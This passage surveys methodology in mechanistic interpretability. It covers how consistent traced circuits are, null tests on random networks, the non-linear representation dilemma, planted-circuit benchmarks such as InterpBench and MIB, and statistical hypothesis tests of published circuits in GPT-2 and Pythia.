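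Changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits made of heads and layers had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. A high consistency score from one method may partly reflect that method's tendency to select certain kinds of component.

Neurons may have low consistency because different examples require different neurons, rather than because the neurons behave unpredictably. An experiment with learned features in Gemma-2-2B supports this explanation. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's highest-scoring 10% of features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features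 that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

Learned features otherwise behaved much like neurons. They were about as specific, and their average consistency in this model was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Heads and layers were at least 91% consistent on every task. A larger dictionary didn't make learned features more consistent on the three tasks the researchers checked.

In these experiments, which cover small models and tasks with short answers, neither size of unit gives a circuit that is specific to one task and also recurs across that task's prompts. A pathway might still keep the same structure while different neurons fill its roles on different prompts, but comparing lists of neurons can't reveal this.

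### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges compute different things. In their main task, the model has to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, it should predict "D". The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are used, so the researchers could change the tokens without changing the task.

They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appears in Pythia's training data, and added a control set that mixed tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five sets in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The edges differed between bands, and circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. A researcher comparing only the diagrams might conclude that the model handles rare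 and common tokens by different mechanisms.

The researchers checked this by running each circuit on the other bands. Edges found only with rare tokens improved performance across the bands. If these edges performed a special computation for rare tokens, they should have helped much more with those than with common ones. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

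The researchers also used interchange interventions, swapping activations between runs with tokens of different frequencies. The activations were interchangeable, which is stronger evidence for a common computation than good performance on another frequency band, because two circuits could both perform well while working differently.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. After one cue, the model must copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. The researchers first used ablations to confirm that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. With the same search and comparison, they then detected differences in both the edges and what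 the circuits did. A smaller set of experiments on subject-verb agreement in Pythia gave results like those for copying, though it didn't include every test.

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this variation. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections, or edges, if the circuit contains at least one of them. If a circuit uses one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, for example, the test keeps all 50, so the circuit may succeed because of edges outside it. This method raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. To test a claim about specific edges, researchers need to keep only those edges.

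The experiments could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also didn't examine separate token positions or features within a component, where the model might still treat rare and common tokens differently. Because the shared core comes from one task at a time, its stability across frequency bands doesn't show that it is specific to copying. Showing that would require a comparison with other tasks, like Li and Subramani's.

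If the result holds more widely, the edges that recur in most searches, or the computation that several interchangeable sets of edges carry out, are better candidates for a discrete unit than the list of edges from a single search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

However, researchers can't assume that different circuits for one behaviour are interchangeable. The copying circuits passed a test on new tokens, but some of the sparse model's pronoun circuits failed a test on new sentences. To decide whether two circuits represent one unit, researchers need inputs for which the possible mechanisms would produce different outputs.

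## What do tracing methods report when the right answer is known?

Repeating a search can show that a circuit is stable, but a method may produce the same error every time. Researchers can check for this by testing the method on networks where the right answer is known. They can use a network that has no mechanism for the task, where any pathway the method finds is suspect. They can also build a pathway into a network themselves and see whether the method finds the right edges.

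### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found areas of the fish whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures.

The error came from not correcting for multiple comparisons. The analysis divides a brain scan into small volumes called voxels and tests each one separately. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 voxels will look significant. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a voxel counts only if noise would produce its result less than once in 200,000 tries.

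*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" for a case where researchers run a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. In its own example, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained version of BERT with random weights, then looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold.

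A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove those correlations. It wouldn't help when an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than the same effect in a random network. The paper therefore distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random starting values or a missing statistical correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when researchers look for a small circuit and the computation uses most of the network.
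- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers measure one thing and report another, for example by treating a probe's success as evidence that the network computes what the probe reads.

*The Dead Salmons* describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and attributes it to two causes. Underspecification means the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, and it mainly affects methods that predict something from activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination means the network has several routes, each enough to produce the behaviour, and it mainly affects ablation and circuit searches. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, but they need more informative interventions to deal with overdetermination.

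The paper illustrates overdetermination with an OR gate whose two input nodes, A and B, both copy the network's input, 0 or 1. A alone, B alone and both together each reproduce the output perfectly when the nodes outside the circuit are set to 0. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break it. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1 while the circuit containing only B predicts 0, which rules out that circuit. The corresponding test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving the circuit with both nodes.

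Testing a tracing method on a random network can show that the method finds explanations too easily, but it can't show whether a circuit in a trained network is the only one.

### Saliency maps and learned features in random networks

An early test of this kind in machine learning used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, and some of the maps still looked plausible. A random network can't recognise a bird, so a map that still outlines the bird must get the outline from the photograph. Maps made from plain gradients changed clearly when the weights were randomised, but maps from guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients to give sharper pictures, hardly changed. Someone looking at a single map, without comparing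 it to one from the randomised network, would have missed the problem.

Researchers use features from sparse autoencoders as nodes, so it matters whether those features reflect anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three untrained versions of each. One version had Pythia's own weights from before training. Another had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The last also had random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

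They also ran a control that should have produced nothing readable. They kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from text that activated them. It then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, features from the trained and untrained versions scored about equally, while those from the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the untrained versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the scores distinguished the two better there than in the largest model.

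A measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did separate the two. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features represent more abstract concepts. In untrained models, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way.

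One feature in an untrained model responded to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. It was simple to describe, but it tracked the word rather than its meaning. By contrast, a feature in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development and was active on both "Development" and "Authority".

High entropy isn't enough to show that a feature is meaningful, because features from the control also had high entropy, responding to many tokens with nothing in common. Only trained models had features that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate descriptions.

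Heap and colleagues didn't test transcoders, whose features are the nodes in attribution graphs, but researchers label those features in a similar way, by looking at the text that activates them. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents something the model learned, especially if the feature responds to only one word.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions seem less vulnerable, because they test whether swapping activations changes the answer as a proposed algorithm predicts. But researchers first have to decide which part of an activation corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. They usually do this by training a map that rearranges the activation into parts. They then swap one part and convert the result back into an activation.

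Distributed alignment search restricts the map to rotations and similar linear operations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and for each possible answer, every layer must have some state that produces it. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and it must solve the task.

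If the map is unrestricted, a swap can give the predicted answer even when the network never computes the hypothesised intermediate value, because the map can compute it instead. In the earlier example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes $x + y$ before it adds $z$. An unrestricted map can identify all three numbers from the activation, add $x$ and $y$, and label the result as the network's value for $x + y$. If a swap then combines $x + y = 9$ with $z = 3$, the map can convert these values back into any activation that makes the network answer 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

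Training may not find such a map even though one provably exists, so the researchers tried several kinds of map on real networks. One network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. With linear maps, the network matched the proposed algorithm well in early layers but much less well in the third, which seemed to show where it held the intermediate results. With flexible non-linear maps, it matched almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer indicated a location. With the most flexible map, even a network with random weights gave the predicted answer on more than 80% of swaps, where guessing would give 50%.

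The result for indirect object identification (IOI) was stronger. Sutter and colleagues tested a proposed algorithm whose single intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names appeared, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size on 100% of swaps. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task, because these models couldn't. The two smallest models never learned the task, and they matched the algorithm less well after training than before.

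One measure, the accuracy of a linear map, did separate trained from random networks. It rose during training roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own performance, and became nearly perfect only by the end. In a separate test, the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. Its accuracy was low, so it had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule for the task. Testing on new sentences with familiar names didn't reveal this, so the usual practice of setting aside some sentences for testing may not be enough.

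Restricting maps to linear operations would avoid the problem, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled reason to do so. A network may store some variables in a non-linear form, which a linear map would miss. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself, which suggests that they had learned part of the task. A perfect score with a flexible map is therefore weak evidence for a pathway. A high score is much better evidence when the map is simple and also works on new names.

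### What a random network still transmits

Unlike a dead salmon's brain, a random network carries information about its input. Its layers scramble the information in the real sentences it receives without destroying it, so a method that finds word features in such a network may be reporting something true.

Heap and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. Language contains many concepts that each appear rarely, and a sparse autoencoder can find this kind of pattern. In a simplified model, they showed that multiplying activations by a random matrix preserves the pattern. Small random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers left open which of these effects explains the features in random transformers.

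*The Dead Salmons* gives further evidence from probes. The researchers compared a trained BERT with 100 copies that had random weights, and calculated

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ is how many of them score at least as high as the trained one. If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained network, $\hat{p} = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Even 20 random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, provided that none of them matches the trained one.

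Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that in the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better in the trained model than in the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because a word's vector already contains a lot of it, and much of that survives a pass through random layers.

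The choice of null model therefore depends on the claim. To test whether Pythia-160M computes where places are in the world, the researchers kept its trained embeddings and randomised only the weights after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The final difference was statistically clear, but much smaller than the gap between the trained model and guessing. A fully random network would have tested a different claim, that the model as a whole had learned some geography.

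Researchers can also reset one block of layers, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy of the model. Resetting a block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.

The objection is strongest for claims about what information a network contains, and weaker for a traced pathway, which is supposed to show that particular components perform a step. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found an effective patching direction even after randomising the weights of an MLP layer. The layer received the relevant signal but hadn't learned to pass it on. Similarly, in the replication with sparse models, pruning produced a circuit for a nonsense rule about pronouns. In both cases the information was present in the network, but the method added the missing step.

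Random networks are also harder to use in circuit searches. They can't do the task, so their logit difference is usually close to zero, and dividing by it gives unstable faithfulness scores. A small circuit that reproduces a random network's output could also be an accurate summary of that network. Researchers who study circuits therefore also need networks with a known mechanism.

### Planting a circuit

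Tracr, which converts a program into weights, provides the simplest case. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that reverses a list, in RASP, whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can do. Tracr assigns each step to a location in the network, so the researcher knows which edges the program needs.

Miller and colleagues showed that search methods can perfectly recover a circuit compiled with Tracr. Compiled programs are a useful minimum test, since a method that fails on one is unlikely to work on a language model. But success doesn't show much about harder cases, because Tracr gives each variable its own place and leaves most weights at zero, whereas training produces dense weights and overlapping signals.

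*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) plants circuits by training, which makes the weights look more like those of a normal model. The researchers choose a program and assign each of its variables to a part of an ordinary transformer. During training, they swap activations at one of those parts between two runs and adjust the weights until the model gives the answer that the program would give after the same swap. They also swap activations outside the planned circuit and train the model not to change its answer. The researchers therefore still know which components compute the answer. One of the InterpBench models has a planted circuit for a version of IOI.

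*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) uses that IOI model alongside ordinary language models. Because the IOI model's circuit was planted, *MIB* can check directly whether a method ranks the right edges highest. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A method can score high on this measure and still produce a poor diagram. Suppose a model has 10,000 edges, of which 50 belong to the planted circuit, and a method scores 0.95. On average, 5% of the other 9,950 edges, or about 500, rank above a planted edge. A diagram of the 50 highest-ranked edges could therefore be mostly wrong.

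The other language models in *MIB* have no answer key, so the benchmark scores their circuits by faithfulness at different sizes. Its finding that attribution patching and learned masks do best is therefore mainly about which methods find faithful subgraphs. The same limitation applies to the 2025 competition built on the benchmark. A separate part of *MIB* tests methods for locating a variable within a layer. Distributed alignment search did best there, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the layer's original dimensions. The result for distributed alignment search needs some caution, because a trained direction can have a larger effect than the state that contains it.

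Planted circuits may also be unusually easy to find because of how researchers make them. The training in *InterpBench* stops components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, which removes the backup heads and alternative routes that cause many errors in ordinary models. It also makes the network respond predictably to swapped activations, which most tracing methods rely on. A method therefore probably scores better on planted circuits than it would on circuits that ordinary training produces.

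### Testing published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared two planted circuits, compiled with Tracr, to four that earlier researchers had discovered in trained transformers. Two of the four, the IOI circuit and one that completes a date range with a later year, come from GPT-2 small. The other two come from tiny models without MLP layers. One of these, the induction circuit, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the other completes argument names in Python documentation. All three trained models are old and far smaller than current systems.

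A hypothesis test measures how surprising the data would be if a default assumption, called the null hypothesis, were true. Shi and colleagues began with three strict tests in which the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit. A circuit passes if the data are not surprising enough to reject that description.

The equivalence test's null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other, with the circuit scoring higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The circuit scored higher on 24% of prompts for IOI, 10% for the documentation circuit, 7% for the later-year circuit and 3% for induction, so all four failed. The compiled circuits give exactly the same scores as their models.

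This test can be misleading about individual circuits because it ignores how far a circuit's score is from the model's. If a model's logit difference is always 4 and a circuit's is always 3.99, the circuit fails because it never scores higher. A circuit that scores 8 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest would pass.

In the independence test, researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. The null hypothesis is that they are not. If they are related, something relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. The induction circuit passed and the other three failed.

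The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure how much the score changes. They repeat this many times to estimate how much removing a useless edge changes the score. For each real edge, the null hypothesis is that in over 90% of comparisons, removing it changes the score more than removing a useless edge does. A circuit fails if this hypothesis is rejected for even one edge, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

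| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | IOI | Later year | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The paper contradicts itself about whether the documentation circuit is minimal. It calls the circuit minimal in the main results, but reports in an appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from useless ones. The two GPT-2 circuits are more clearly not minimal, because the researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

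Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a test with too little data may miss a real difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this would happen. Even so, the contrast between the columns suggests that planted circuits are cleaner than most circuits researchers have found in trained models.

### Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs

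The researchers also used two easier tests, in which a circuit only has to do better than random alternatives. The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit is poor, so rejecting the null hypothesis means the circuit passes.

The sufficiency test compares the published circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by following random paths from input to output until it had the required number of edges. The null hypothesis is that the published circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. To reject this at the usual 5% threshold, the published circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. The cutoff is 96 because, if the true rate were exactly 90%, a count of 96 or more would occur only about 2% of the time, while a count of 95 or more would occur almost 6% of the time.

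A hypothetical example with subgraphs of equal size shows how easy this is. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, of which 50 matter for the task. A researcher publishes a circuit of 50 edges that includes 25 of the important ones and 25 useless ones. A random set of 50 edges contains on average

$$50 \times \frac{50}{1{,}000} = 2.5$$

important edges, and almost never as many as ten. If circuits with more of the important edges are more faithful, the published circuit will win all 100 comparisons. The probability of that under the null hypothesis is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, so the circuit passes easily although half of it is wrong and half of the mechanism is missing.

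Shi and colleagues made the test harder by using larger random circuits. The IOI and later-year circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits of 90% of the full model's size, and the induction and documentation circuits beat random circuits of 30% of the full size. These results show that the published circuits are not arbitrary selections, but a large random circuit is a weaker baseline than its size suggests, because a single missing edge may make it perform badly. In the example, a subgraph that keeps each edge with a probability of 90% would keep all 50 important ones only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$ of the time.

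The researchers therefore calculated how often a random circuit of each size contains the whole published circuit. If the published circuit is the real mechanism, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain all of its edges. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the documentation circuit did.

The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the published circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from the rest of the model. The documentation circuit failed when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, including the published circuit.

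In this test, removing either of the two published GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. Removing an edge meant replacing its value with the one it has on a corrupted prompt. Replacing every edge's value produces the model's normal answer to the corrupted prompt, which may be neutral between the right and wrong names. Replacing only the circuit's values leaves the model with a mixture of values from the two prompts, which could push it further from its original answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers set the edges to zero instead. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit may therefore come partly from this mixture, even when the circuit passes a comparison with random subgraphs.
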